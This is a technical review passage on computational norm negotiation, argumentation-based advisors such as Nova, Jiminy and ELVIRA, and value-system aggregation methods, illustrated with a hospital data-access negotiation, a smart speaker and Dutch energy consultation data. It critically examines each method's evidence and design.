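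Before sending its offer, the agent compares it with the opponent's latest. If the opponent's offer scores at least as high, the agent accepts it. Otherwise, the agent sends its own.

### The hospital negotiation in four turns

Aydoğan and colleagues illustrate the method with a short negotiation between the government agency and the hospital administration, which here puts privacy first. The table shortens some of the names.

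| Turn | Party | Offer | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agency | `a(agency, hospital, true, access)` | Opening offer |
| 2 | Hospital | `p(agency, hospital, true, access)` | The authorization becomes a prohibition |
| 3 | Agency | `a(agency, hospital, case, access)` | The prohibition becomes an authorization again, but the agency must present a case |
| 4 | Hospital | `a(officer, hospital, case, access)` | Only one officer has access |

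The small graph above contains all of these norms, so we can follow the hospital's reasoning with the illustrative weights. Suppose the deadline is five minutes. At the start, the hospital has a target depth of 5 and replies to the agency's demand with a complete ban.

Suppose the agency makes its second offer after three minutes, when the hospital's target depth has fallen to 2. The agency's offer, access for the whole agency in a security case, scores 0.3 for the hospital. The hospital's next offer, access for one officer in a security case, scores 0.6, so the hospital rejects the agency's offer and sends its own. Its own offer is still a large concession compared with the ban.

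If the agency rejected this and repeated its second offer after four minutes, the hospital's target depth would be 1. Two norms are tied at that depth, and the hospital would choose the one more similar to the agency's latest offer. That norm is the offer itself, so the hospital would accept it. One minute of waiting would thus give the whole agency access instead of one officer.

An agency that kept repeating its opening demand could do even better, because at the deadline the target depth is 0, and the hospital then accepts unconditional access for everyone in the agency. The published algorithm only lets the agent make or accept an offer, although the protocol would also allow it to walk away. The algorithm does not compare offers with what would happen if the two sides failed to agree, such as the agency having to seek a court order each time. A hospital that used Nova for a real negotiation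 would need to add a minimum acceptable score, and perhaps rule out norms that involve values its principals refuse to trade.

### What the scores leave out

Nova counts the improving steps that lead to an offer but does not measure the size of each improvement. Aydoğan and colleagues do not discuss how this affects the outcome, but the small example shows two consequences.

First, the weights may hardly matter. In the example, every step trades national security for privacy, so every step has the same score. If the hospital's weights were 0.8 for privacy and 0.1 for national security, each step would score 0.7 instead of 0.3, but the hospital would still make the same offers at the same times and accept the same ones. A hospital that slightly prefers privacy to security therefore bargains exactly as hard as one that cares almost only about privacy. The size of the weights matters only when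 some steps involve a different mix of values, as when the parties choose between written and verbal consent.

The choice of roles in the ontology can affect an offer's value more than the weights do. If a security unit is added between the agency and the officer, the hospital can narrow access in two steps, from the agency to the unit and from the unit to the officer, and each step scores 0.3. Restricting access to one officer is then worth 0.6 to the hospital, twice as much as before, although it protects patients no more than it did.

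The addition changes which concessions the hospital prefers, even though nobody has changed their mind about privacy. Before it, the hospital was indifferent between giving one officer unconditional access and giving the whole agency access in a security case. Afterwards it prefers the first by 0.6 to 0.3, so it would rather give up the requirement to present a case than extend access to the whole agency. Since all parties share the list of roles, whoever writes it can influence the agreement without making an offer, and the other parties may not notice.

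The opponent's opening offer also influences the agent, because the graph starts from it. If it is the worst possible offer for the agent, the graph is deep and takes longer to build. Aydoğan and colleagues expect the agent to concede slowly in that case and to seem less cooperative. If the opening offer is reasonable, the graph is smaller and the agent should seem more accommodating.

### Testing Nova with students

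Aydoğan and colleagues tested Nova on 16 computer science students. Each student played the government agency and negotiated with a program that played the hospital. The students built their offers from four menus, choosing who would have access, whether the norm was "may" or "should not", what it covered and under which condition it applied. They had five minutes to reach an agreement.

The instructions told the students what to want. For example, the agency preferred modifying records to sharing them, and sharing them to merely reading them. Among the conditions, it liked "always" best and the patient's consent least. The researchers randomly assigned the students to two settings with different minimum demands:

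- In the *challenging* setting, seven students needed access without any restrictions, for either the agency or an officer.
- In the *concession* setting, nine students could settle for access by one officer who presented a national security case.

Each student negotiated with both Nova and a simpler baseline program, without knowing which was which. The baseline used the same graph but conceded one level of depth per round regardless of the time. When several offers had the same depth, it chose one at random.

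The researchers measured *social welfare*, the average of the hospital's and the agency's scores on a scale from 0 to 1. They also counted the rounds and asked the students to rate the agreement from 0 to 10. The students then rated, on a seven-point scale, how collaborative the program had been and whether its way of negotiating made sense to them. The researchers took the second rating as a measure of transparency.

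| Measure | Challenging: Nova | Challenging: baseline | Concession: Nova | Concession: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social welfare | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Rounds | 8.71 | 11 | 8.56 | 9.78 |
| Rating of the agreement | 6.43 | 3.71 | 7.78 | 4.56 |
| Collaboration | 4.50 | 3.21 | 4.78 | 3.33 |
| Transparency | 4.86 | 4.71 | 4.78 | 4.00 |

Nova did better on every measure, but only three of the ten differences are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. These are the rating of the agreement, collaboration and transparency, all in the concession setting. All three reflect how students felt about the negotiation. The paper mentions no correction for making ten comparisons.

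The differences in social welfare are large, about one standard deviation in the challenging setting and slightly less in the concession setting. But there were so few students that chance remains a plausible explanation (p = 0.08 and p = 0.09). The evidence that Nova needs fewer rounds is even weaker (p = 0.27 and p = 0.37). The abstract's claim that Nova "reaches better agreements" faster is therefore stronger than the results support.

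It is also doubtful that Nova led to better agreements. Three students in each setting reached no agreement with the baseline, which the researchers give as the reason for its low social welfare. If they counted each failure as 0, the students who did reach an agreement had an average social welfare of about 0.49 in the challenging setting and 0.50 in the concession setting, practically the same as with Nova. Nova's advantage would then be that it helped more people reach an agreement, which is still valuable.

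Counting a failure as 0 also assumes that both sides get nothing without a deal. A hospital that wants to protect its patients' privacy might prefer no agreement to many of the available ones. Because the paper reports only the average of the two scores, readers can't tell whether Nova's higher social welfare came partly at the hospital's expense. The students who rated the agreements were all on the agency's side.

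The hospital's concessions seem to have been important, judging by the records of individual negotiations. Negotiations with the baseline often lasted 10 to 15 rounds, with the student proposing authorizations and the program replying with prohibitions. They tended to end in a prohibition or no agreement. Most negotiations with Nova ended in an authorization, which the students wanted. One student reached no agreement with the baseline after 10 rounds but obtained an authorization from Nova in 12. Nova offered another student an authorization, and the student bargained for five more rounds to revise it. According to the researchers, longer negotiations like this one produced more precise norms, with a specific role or additional conditions.

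A simple explanation for this pattern is that Nova concedes faster. A student who takes half a minute over each offer has about ten rounds before the deadline. In that time Nova moves down the whole graph, however deep it is, while the baseline moves down only about ten levels. Unlike the baseline, Nova also chooses offers that resemble the student's. Because the two programs differ in both timing and choice of offers, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

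The order of the negotiations is another problem. All the students were instructed to negotiate with Nova first and the baseline second. They may have been tired or bored by the second negotiation, or may have expected the baseline, which conceded more slowly, to be as generous as Nova. But practice should have helped them with the baseline. Having half the students start with the baseline would have made the comparison fairer.

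The baseline was also weak. The researchers considered using agents from an annual competition for negotiating programs, but those agents need a numerical score for every part of an offer, and Nova is designed to work without such scores. Comparing Nova with an agent that had the scores would at least have shown how much the parties lose without them.

Finally, the test covered only a small part of what Nova is meant to do. It involved two parties, although Nova uses the stacked protocol so that it can handle more. An offer can in principle be a whole specification, but each offer in the test contained a single norm about access to data, so the students could not trade one norm for another, as the Hollywood writers and studios did. The students also had no stake in the result, and nobody represented the patients.

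Aydoğan and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They suggest experiments with more parties, several norms and additional baselines, such as altruistic, selfish and random agents. They propose a larger study that could include people negotiating with each other. They would also like the agent to explain which values it prioritises and why it rejects an offer. In 2021 they knew of no other program that negotiated norms, and no follow-up test or direct successor appears to have been published since.

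Other researchers have moved towards agents that bargain in ordinary language. In *SCARCE* (2026), AI coding agents bargain over their places in a queue, sometimes offering information in exchange for a better place. By bargaining, they can converge on norms. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI agents make commitments to each other about their values. These would cover the outcomes an agent cares about and the norms it will follow in a wide range of situations, including ones the parties did not discuss. The paper leaves open how to formalise these commitments so that they guarantee cooperation.

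## Settling conflicts between norms by argument

When a Nova agent turns down an offer, it replies with another offer and gives no reason. If the hospital rejects a request for a patient's file, the agency cannot tell whether the hospital doubts that the security case is genuine or just wants better terms. Sending a copy of the case might remove the doubt without any concession from the agency, but offering better terms would require one.

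An argument can change what a party believes, and therefore which offers it finds acceptable, whereas an offer changes only what the party can get. Amgoud and Vesic (2012), in *A formal analysis of the role of argumentation in negotiation dialogues*, show that exchanging arguments can improve the outcome in their model and never makes it worse. This result applies to idealised agents. People can waste time arguing or be persuaded by a false argument that is put well, so the result is a reason to try argument but does not guarantee that it will help.

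### Which arguments can stand together

Programs that settle disputes this way usually build on *abstract argumentation*, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. It ignores what the arguments are about and records only which ones attack which others. Suppose an officer asks a hospital for a file, and three arguments come up:

- A: The officer may read the file, because he has presented a security case about this patient.
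- B: The case is about somebody else, because the name on it is not the name on the file.
- C: The patient changed her name last year, and both names are hers.

Suppose argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so we accept it and reject B. No other argument attacks A, so we accept A too. The set of accepted arguments is {A, C}.

Dung's definitions generalise this reasoning. A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks another. It *defends* an argument if it attacks every argument that attacks it. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is *admissible*. The set {A} is not admissible because A does not attack B, but {A, C} is admissible because C does.

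We can now add argument D, that the officer may not read the file, because the patient has refused consent. A and D contradict each other, so each attacks the other. This leaves two admissible sets that cannot be enlarged and stay admissible, {A, C} and {C, D}, which are called *preferred extensions*. A more cautious rule accepts only the arguments that can be defended without choosing between A and D. This gives the *grounded extension*, which contains only C.

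The arguments have settled whose file it is, but not whether security should override consent. A program that has to act still needs a way to choose between the two sets.

### The Jiminy advisor

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes Jiminy, a software component that advises a device when the device's stakeholders disagree about what it should do. Each stakeholder has an *avatar*, a set of norms that an engineer collects in advance because the device cannot consult a manufacturer or a legislator before every decision. The norms have the form "if this, then that" and, like the SLEEC rules for the body sensor network, do not specify who is accountable to whom.

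Most of these norms state obligations. Some classify facts, such as counting a signature as a contract, and some grant permissions. Permissions override obligations because they describe exceptions.

The program first checks whether any norm applies to the situation. If none does, the device acts as it normally would. Otherwise, the program looks for an action that satisfies every avatar's norms. For example, a system that runs a hospital building detects smoke and can either sound the fire alarm or alert the nurses' station. If all the avatars' norms favour the alarm, the system sounds it. The program uses argument only when no available action satisfies every avatar's norms.

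In the main example, a smart speaker made by a company registered in Norway records a household and picks up signs of a grave danger to society. Three avatars supply the norms:

| Avatar | Norms |
|---|---|
| The law | A manufacturer's device should comply with the law. A company that does business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. |
| The user | A device that collects data should protect its users' privacy. A device that finds a grave threat should report it. |
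| The manufacturer | A device that finds a grave threat should collect data without permission. Being registered in Norway counts as doing business there. |

A norm yields an argument when its condition holds. The program also has a list of conclusions that conflict. For instance, protecting privacy conflicts with collecting data without permission. With these it goes through four steps:

| Step | What the program considers | What it finds |
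|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each avatar alone | The law: comply with the law. The user: protect privacy. The manufacturer: collect data without permission. |
| 2 | All the avatars' arguments together | Either collect data without permission and report the threat, or protect privacy |
| 3 | All the avatars' norms together | Either comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat, or collect data without permission and report the threat, or comply with the GDPR and protect privacy |
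| 4 | The same, with a ranking of the stakeholders | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat |

The user's avatar has its own conflict, between privacy and reporting. In the list of conflicts, the privacy argument attacks the reporting argument but not the reverse, so privacy wins in step 1.

Step 3 produces a new argument that neither avatar could make alone. The manufacturer's norm establishes that the company does business in Norway, and the law's norm then requires the speaker to comply with the GDPR. Here the new argument only makes the choice harder, but combining norms helps in a variation of the example, where Liao and colleagues replace the GDPR norm with a legal permission not to protect privacy. Together with the manufacturer's norm, this permission defeats the privacy argument, and the program chooses to report the threat without having to rank anyone.

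In step 4, the program applies its own ranking rules. The law takes priority over the manufacturer whenever the device collects data. The law also takes priority over the user if the device has found a threat; otherwise, the user takes priority over the law. Who prevails therefore depends on the circumstances and on who wrote the rules. Liao and colleagues take the rules as given and say that their source depends on the application. They add a safeguard against stakeholders who try to promote themselves. For example, if the police outrank the household in an emergency, they cannot use that rank to restore a claim of emergency that the household has already refuted.

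The ranking may still leave several conflicting options, or none. The program can then let the device choose freely, or pass on the obligations from a largest possible group of compatible options. Liao and colleagues give no general rule for this case.

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes an earlier version of the system, which ranked values instead of stakeholders. In its example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana and has to decide whether to call the police. The argument for calling them is based on legality and health. The arguments against are based on responsibility, the family's autonomy, privacy, good service to customers and also health. Legality ranks highest and health lowest.

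One way to compare the two sides is to check whether each value on one side has a match on the other that is at least as important. This favours the police, because legality outranks every other value. Comparing only the lowest-ranked value on each side gives a tie, because that value is health on both sides. So a complete ranking of the values was still not enough to decide whether the house should call the police.

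### Bargaining over police files

Dijkstra, Prakken and de Vey Mestdagh (2007), in *An Implementation of Norm-based Agent Negotiation*, designed agents that talk to each other, which Jiminy's stakeholders never do. They worked on information exchange between Dutch police departments, which are often reluctant to share files even when the law allows it. The departments worry about exposing their informants, because a suspect who hears a detail that only one other person knew can identify the informant. Informants supplied about 80 per cent of the information on serious crime in the departments the researchers examined.

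One agent requests information, and the other goes through four checks:

1. If it can show that it is obliged to share the information, it accepts.
2. If it can show that sharing is forbidden, it rejects the request.
3. If sharing would not harm its own department's interests, it accepts.
4. Otherwise it looks for the smallest set of conditions that would make sharing both lawful and harmless to those interests. If it finds one, it offers the information on those conditions. If not, it rejects the request.

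"Smallest" means that the agent could not drop any of the conditions without the problem returning. This way of bargaining is more cooperative than Nova's, because the agent asks only for what it needs from the start. That suits departments of the same police force, but it would leave a hospital with little to trade when negotiating with an agency that bargains hard.

In the worked example, an agent asks for everything another region knows about "Soprano". The responding agent finds a matching item and no rule that requires or forbids sharing it. But a suspect could trace the item to an informant, whose identity the department wants to protect. Under one of the responding agent's rules, information used only for statistics does not reveal an informant, so the agent offers the item for statistical purposes only, and the other agent accepts.

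The design also lets agents question a refusal. In another example, an officer asks for information about trade in explosives. The other side refuses and, when he asks why, explains that sharing could endanger an investigation. He replies that the matter is of national importance. The other side concedes that sharing is not forbidden in this case and offers the information on the condition that he does not pass it to any other officer. His argument removed the prohibition, and a better offer could not have done so if the other side sincerely believed that sharing was forbidden.

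How readily an agent shares also depends on the standard of proof its designers choose. They can require a *justified* argument, one in the grounded extension, or accept a *defensible* one, which no justified argument has defeated. The agent in the Soprano example requires justified arguments, so if the arguments for and against a prohibition attack each other and neither wins, it does not treat sharing as forbidden and goes on to consider its own interests. Someone whose name is in the file would probably prefer that a defensible argument for the prohibition be enough to block sharing.

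Dijkstra and colleagues programmed the four checks, but their reasoning engine could not search for conditions, so they searched for them by hand. They had not yet built the part in which agents persuade each other, and the agents' rules did not fully cover the relevant regulations. Police officers had not tried the system.

### Choosing who sees a group photo

People in a group photo often disagree about who should see it, and on most social networks whoever uploads the photo decides. *ELVIRA* (Mosca and Such, 2021) presents a software agent that helps them choose an audience together. Each person has their own agent, which takes into account the audience they prefer and how they rank four broad values: getting one's own way, accommodating others, caution, and openness to solutions nobody had asked for.

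The agent scores each possible audience by multiplying the user's potential gain or loss from that audience by a measure of how well the choice fits the user's values. To calculate this measure, the agent adds points for each value the choice promotes and subtracts points for each value it demotes, with the highest-ranked value worth 4 points and the lowest worth 1.

Suppose Alice ranks accommodating others first, then caution, openness and getting her own way. If she insists on the audience she prefers, she gains 1 point for getting her own way but loses 4 for not accommodating others and 2 for not being open, a total of −5. If she accepts Bob's more restrictive audience, she gains 4 points for accommodating others and 3 for caution but loses 2 for not being open and 1 for not getting her own way, a total of 4. The uploader's agent then adds up everyone's scores for each audience.

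ELVIRA therefore finds the solution mainly by using the scores, and uses arguments mainly to justify it to the users. Mosca and Such report that people in a user study found ELVIRA's solutions more acceptable, and its explanations more satisfactory, than those of existing approaches. *An explainable assistant for multiuser privacy* (2022), a longer account of the agent, reports simulations and two user studies with similar conclusions.

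The simulations are weaker evidence for ELVIRA than the user studies. ELVIRA achieved the best trade-off between users' gains and their values in the simulations, but its scores are designed to maximise something close to that trade-off. The user studies could more easily have produced unfavourable results. However, people can find an explanation satisfying without understanding it. The agent is also meant for friends who want to agree, and it might be harder to satisfy parties such as a hospital and a security agency.

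### Who writes the arguments

Jiminy's stakeholders supply their own norms, but they must all use the same vocabulary, facts and list of conflicts. In the smart speaker example, this list includes the strange entry that complying with the law conflicts with protecting privacy. Because of this entry, once the law outranks the user, the law's argument defeats the privacy argument, which was the only one against reporting the threat. If this entry alone were removed, the same four steps would lead the speaker to protect privacy and not report the threat.

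The entry also makes the user outrank the law when there is no threat, and the program then recommends complying with the GDPR but drops the duty to comply with the law. Liao and colleagues needed a conflict to illustrate their method, and a careful engineer would presumably have corrected this one, but nothing in the procedure would have revealed it.

The stakeholders also have to foresee the situations in which the device will need advice, and someone has to amend the norms if the stakeholders miss one. Most households could not write such norms themselves, but programs that use language models to mediate let people give their reasons in ordinary sentences.

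Jiminy can draw new conclusions, as with the GDPR, but only from norms it has been given. It would not suggest reporting the threat without naming the household unless that option followed from an avatar's norms. The police agent likewise takes its conditions from its existing rules. ELVIRA can go a little further. It can consider one audience computed from everyone's preferences and a blurred or cropped version of the photo, but for three people this gives at most eight options. Nova, by contrast, can arrive at a norm that neither side had in mind.

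Computation time is another problem. The number of possible sets of arguments doubles with each new argument, so ten arguments form 1,024 sets and thirty form more than a billion. Good algorithms avoid checking most of them, but hard cases can still take too long. For self-driving cars, Liao and colleagues suggest stopping when time runs out and using the best recommendation so far. Stopping early is risky, because in the speaker example neither option left after step 2 includes complying with the law. Programs can find the grounded extension much faster, but in this example it would contain no recommendation in steps 2 and 3.

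Liao and colleagues support their method with worked examples and proofs, not with trials by manufacturers or households. In the 2023 version, the avatars never revise their norms, however good the other side's arguments are. The University of Luxembourg's *Publications* page mentions a later "Dialogue Jiminy", which may bring the stakeholders closer to an actual discussion. Dijkstra and colleagues planned for agents that change their minds but had not built them. The ability to change minds, which is the main advantage of argument over an exchange of offers, therefore has the least evidence behind it.

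### A record that people can inspect

Defenders of these methods can point out that they leave a record of the reasons for a decision. Suppose the household asks why the speaker reported them. The record shows that the program accepted the argument for reporting because it rejected the only argument against it, the one about privacy. It rejected the privacy argument because the law's argument defeated it, under a rule that ranks the law above the user when there is a threat. The household can then dispute a particular step, for example by showing that the "threat" came from a television drama. If the program had compared two weighted sums, the household would learn only that reporting scored higher, and would have to ask where the weights came from.

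Liao and colleagues also see a legal use for such records, because the GDPR gives people affected by automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) suggests that argument, by conveying a sense of cause, may make an agent's decisions easier to explain.

The strange entry in the speaker's list of conflicts supports the defenders' case. Anyone who traces the chain of arguments back from the decision to report will find the entry, whereas a similar mistake inside a trained neural network could stay hidden for years. This helps only if somebody looks and the household gets the chain in words it can understand. The chain ends at the ranking rule, so if the household asks why the law should outrank it, the program has no further argument to show, and the people who wrote the rule will have to defend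 it.

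## Computing a compromise among many value systems

Nova, Jiminy and ELVIRA each serve a handful of parties, but exchanging offers stops working long before a negotiation includes a whole town. Suppose 1,000 people use the stacked protocol, under which everyone must accept the same offer, and each person independently has a 99 per cent chance of accepting it. The chance that all 999 others accept one person's offer is about 1 in 23,000. If every turn takes a minute, one round lasts almost 17 hours. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) adds that negotiation often fails when the parties differ a lot, which is more likely in a large population.

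Aggregation avoids this by collecting each person's value system once and computing a compromise with a formula. No individual can block the result, but nobody has agreed to it either, so its legitimacy depends on whether people accept the formula.

### One compromise for everybody

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of four friends deciding how to travel. Each friend judges a private car and car sharing on three values (power, tradition and safety), using a scale from 1 to 7. Their judgements for the safety of a private car are 7, 3, 3 and 1, which the group needs to combine into a single number.

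Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, choose the number that is closest to everyone's judgements, and let the user decide what "closest" means. They look for the compromise `x` that minimises

`[ Σ w_i × |x_i − x|^p ]^(1/p)`

Here `x_i` is person `i`'s judgement and `w_i` is that person's influence, which is 1 if everyone counts equally. The number `p` determines how much large disagreements matter compared with small ones. The program applies the formula to every entry in the table of judgements, and separately to the importance that people give to each value. For the four friends it gives these results:

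| Rule | Compromise | Sum of the four distances | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| `p = 1` | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| `p = 2` | 3.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| `p = ∞` | 4 | 8 | 3 |

With `p = 1` the compromise is the median. Lera-Leri and colleagues call this the utilitarian choice because it minimises the total distance, regardless of how it is distributed. It favours the majority. If the friend who judged the car at 7 changed that to 4, the compromise would still be 3.

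With `p = 2`, the compromise is the mean. Squaring the distances makes one distance of 4 count as much as sixteen distances of 1, so the result moves towards the friend at 7.

With `p = ∞` only the largest distance matters, and the compromise lies halfway between the two extremes. This is the egalitarian choice, which protects whoever is worst off. The two friends in the middle have no influence on the result, even if both move to 6.

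Both extremes have well-known weaknesses. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) illustrates them with three people whose welfare lies between 0 and 1. A rule based only on the worst-off person's welfare ranks (1, 0.9, 0.1) and (1, 0.8, 0.1) equally, although the first is better for one person and worse for nobody. The *leximin* rule avoids this by comparing the second-worst-off when the worst-off are equal. A rule that maximises the average ranks (1, 0, 0) above (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), giving everything to one person for a slightly higher total.

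#### What happens with hundreds of people

Lera-Leri and colleagues tried their method on a 2020 consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. Residents divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices in writing. The most popular policy, with 29 points on average, was for the municipality to take the lead. A program had used the points and explanations to estimate how each of 795 residents ranked five values and which values they considered relevant to each policy.

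The table gives the average position of each value in the compromise ranking, where 1 would be the most important.

| Rule | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `p = 1` | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| `p = 2` | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| `p = ∞` | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The egalitarian rule ties all five values, so it gives the municipality no guidance. Both extreme rules also fail to identify which values are relevant to which policies. Residents answered yes or no for each pair of value and policy, and the most common link, between leadership and the municipality taking the lead, came from 45.2 per cent of them. Since that is less than half, no value counts as relevant to any policy under the utilitarian rule. The egalitarian rule sets every entry at exactly 0.5, because at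 least one resident said yes and at least one said no to each pair. Those two answers are enough to fix an entry at 0.5, whatever the other 793 residents say.

Protecting the person furthest from the compromise can make sense in a small group, but a large group nearly always has somebody at each end of the scale, so the rule gives the midpoint whatever everyone else thinks. The mean at least reflects that 45.2 per cent saw a link.

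A second test used the European Values Study, a large survey, to compare 34 countries on religiosity and "permissiveness". Lera-Leri and colleagues set each country's weight on religiosity to the share of its people who consider religion important. If all countries count equally, the utilitarian compromise gives religiosity a weight of 0.504, slightly more than permissiveness. If countries count by population, religiosity's weight falls to 0.444, less than that of permissiveness. The egalitarian rule gives religiosity 0.58 regardless of population, which is halfway between Georgia at 0.94 and the Czech Republic at 0.22.

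So the ranking of the two values depends on whether we count countries or people, and on `p`. Lera-Leri and colleagues also find that the same `p` can have different effects on different data. At `p = 8`, the Dutch compromise leans towards the egalitarian one, while the European compromise is already practically identical to it. They advise decision-makers to plot the results for a range of `p` before choosing. Plotting helps decision-makers understand the rule, but it also lets an official see all the outcomes and then adopt the ethical principle that produces the preferred one. Fixing `p` before anyone has seen the results would prevent this, but might produce a rule that ties everything.

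### Letting people form several agreements

No choice of `p` brings the compromise close to the friend who judged the private car at 7. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues therefore drop the requirement that there be only one. In their method, an agent represents each person and has two limits, one on differences in judgements and one on differences in weights. The agents then repeat three steps:

1. Each agent moves its judgements and weights part of the way towards those of its *neighbours*, the agents it has a link with.
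2. At the same time, it pulls back towards what its own person originally said. This pull gets weaker from round to round, so that linked agents eventually settle on the same position.
3. The agents check their links. Two agents keep or form a link only if the differences between them are below both agents' limits.

When the positions stop changing, each group of agents still connected by links has its own agreement. If the limits are wide enough, all the agents form one group, and the method produces a single compromise.

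The pull towards a person's own judgement comes from a utility function. For one entry in the table it is

`u = −((x − own judgement) / (1 − w))²`

where `w` is the weight that the person gives to the value in question. Utility is 0 if the compromise equals the person's own judgement, and falls faster for people who care more about the value. The friends' weights on safety are 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4, in the same order as their judgements of 7, 3, 3 and 1. The compromise that maximises the sum of their utilities is about 3.05.

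That is lower than the mean of 3.5 because the friend at 7 gives safety the least weight and so has the least pull. The second friend's pull is four times as strong. If someone put a weight of 0.9 on safety, their pull would be 64 times the first friend's. This gives more pull both to people who really care about safety and to people who exaggerate how much they care.

#### The four friends in groups

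Suppose each friend accepts a difference in judgements of up to 7 and has a generous limit on weights. The difference in judgements is the square root of the summed squared differences over all six entries. Friends 2 and 3 are 6.6 apart and friends 3 and 4 are 4.7 apart, so each pair forms a link. Friend 1 is at least 8.1 from everyone else and forms no links. Friends 2 and 4 are also 8.1 apart, so they are not linked directly, but both are linked to friend 3.

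If each agent moves a quarter of the way towards each neighbour, the three linked judgements of the car's safety go from 3, 3 and 1 to 3, 2.5 and 1.5 in the first round. Friends 2 and 4 are then only 6.1 apart across all entries, close enough to form a link. Friend 2 has meanwhile moved away from friend 1, from a distance of 8.1 to 8.8. An agent that joins one group can thus end up too far from another to link with it.

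The three linked friends settle on about 2.5 for the car's safety, and friend 1 keeps 7. The next table gives each friend's loss, which is the utility without its minus sign.

| Friend | Own judgement | Loss with one compromise (3.05) | Loss with two groups (7 and 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 24.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 11.7 | 6.2 |

Grouping reduces the total loss from about 36 to about 8, but it leaves friends 2 and 3 worse off. With a single compromise, the friends at 7 and 1 pulled in opposite directions, so the result was almost exactly what friends 2 and 3 wanted. Once friend 1 leaves their group, nobody offsets friend 4's pull on the compromise. People in the middle of a dispute may therefore have good reason to oppose splitting up, at least on this one entry.

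When all the values are considered together, friend 1 prefers the private car and the other three prefer car sharing. A single compromise would put all four in a shared car, while with two agreements friend 1 would drive alone.

#### Limits and privacy

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues intend the limits to keep anyone from ending up with an agreement too far from their own value system. The published formula does not guarantee this, because it compares the agents' current positions with each other, not with their starting positions. Suppose four agents with equal weights start at 0, 1, 2 and 3, each with a limit of 1.1. Each is close enough to the next to form a link, and if they move in small steps, all four end up at 1.5. The two outer agents have then moved 1.5, more than their limit of 1.1. Also checking each agent's distance from its starting point would fix this, but would produce more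 groups.

One argument for a decentralised method is privacy, since no central server has to store everyone's values. But in the first round, each agent shares its person's complete value system with its neighbours. In a hospital, this could mean that a nurse's views on abortion or assisted dying go to colleagues instead of to a server, which is not obviously an improvement. Hiding or blurring the first messages might protect privacy better.

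### Testing several agreements

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method on the same two sources, with 876 Dutch residents and 36 European countries. They gave every participant the same limits on how far to concede, based on the quartiles of the differences between pairs of participants. They did not ask participants for their own limits. They let every agent contact every other agent in every round, so they did not test how the method works when people know only a few others.

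| Limits on concessions | Groups among the Dutch residents | Groups among the European countries |
|---|---|---|
| First quartile | 45 | 11 |
| Second quartile | 8 | 2 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest difference | 1 | not tested |

Among the Dutch residents, tighter limits produced groups with more similar members. The average distance between members' judgements fell from 2.47 with a single group to 0.84 with eight. The new method also gave more people high utilities than Lera-Leri and colleagues' utilitarian rule did. The egalitarian rule gave everyone a similar utility for the judgements, between −12.33 and −8, but most people had lower utility than under the new method.

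Higher utilities alone are weak evidence for the method. The method maximises the same utility function that the researchers used to score the results, whereas the older rules minimise something else. Utility also tends to rise when groups shrink, and a person alone in a group has a perfect score. With the tightest limits, the 45 Dutch groups were one large group and many much smaller ones, often of a single person. It is odd to count these people as successes, since they have not agreed with anybody. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues prefer the version with eight groups, which achieves nearly the same range of utilities and is easier to interpret.

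The eight groups disagree about energy policy in ways that a single compromise hides. One group ranks becoming a major energy supplier for the Netherlands first, and another ranks it last. Each of the six policies ranks first or ties for first in at least one group. The paper does not give the groups' sizes, which a municipality would want to know before changing its plans.

Of the two European groups, the first contains mostly Eastern European countries, along with Italy and Portugal, and leans towards religiosity. The second is mostly Western European and leans towards permissiveness. On a scale from −1 to 1, non-religious people's judgement of parenthood by homosexual couples is −0.38 in the first group and 0.32 in the second. Lera-Leri and colleagues' mean for all countries was −0.03, which is far from both.

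Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that the religious group judges both divorce and homosexual parenthood more favourably. They probably mixed up the labels. In the earlier study's data, people in Georgia, the most religious country, judge both very negatively, while people in largely non-religious Denmark judge both positively.

### Polis and a constitution written by the public

Polis, an online tool for large consultations, identifies the camps among its participants and then looks for statements that every camp supports. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The software places people who vote alike in the same *opinion group*. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, this is partly so that participants can see where they stand and what common ground exists.

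To find that common ground, Polis estimates for each group the probability that a random member agrees with a statement, and multiplies the results. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the estimate for one group as

`(number who agree + 1) / (number of votes + 2)`

The added numbers make the estimate one half when nobody has voted, and they hardly matter once many people have.

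Suppose 700 people belong to group A and 300 to group B, and 75 per cent of all participants support each of two statements. If 90 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B support the first, it scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If 75 per cent of each group supports the second, it scores 0.56. A simple vote would rank them equally, but Polis ranks the second higher. Even a small group can keep a statement's score low by opposing it together, much as a few strong objections can rule out an option under value dams and flows.

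A minority gets this protection only if the software puts its members in the same group. If their votes on other topics had scattered the 300 people in B across several groups, their opposition would have counted for much less. The number of groups also affects the score. A statement with 80 per cent support in every group scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.41 with four. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score depends heavily on how the software forms the groups. Its *Criticisms of the Methodology* also reports doubts about whether Polis is a survey or a tool for building consensus, since participants may see results while they are still voting.

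#### Collective Constitutional AI

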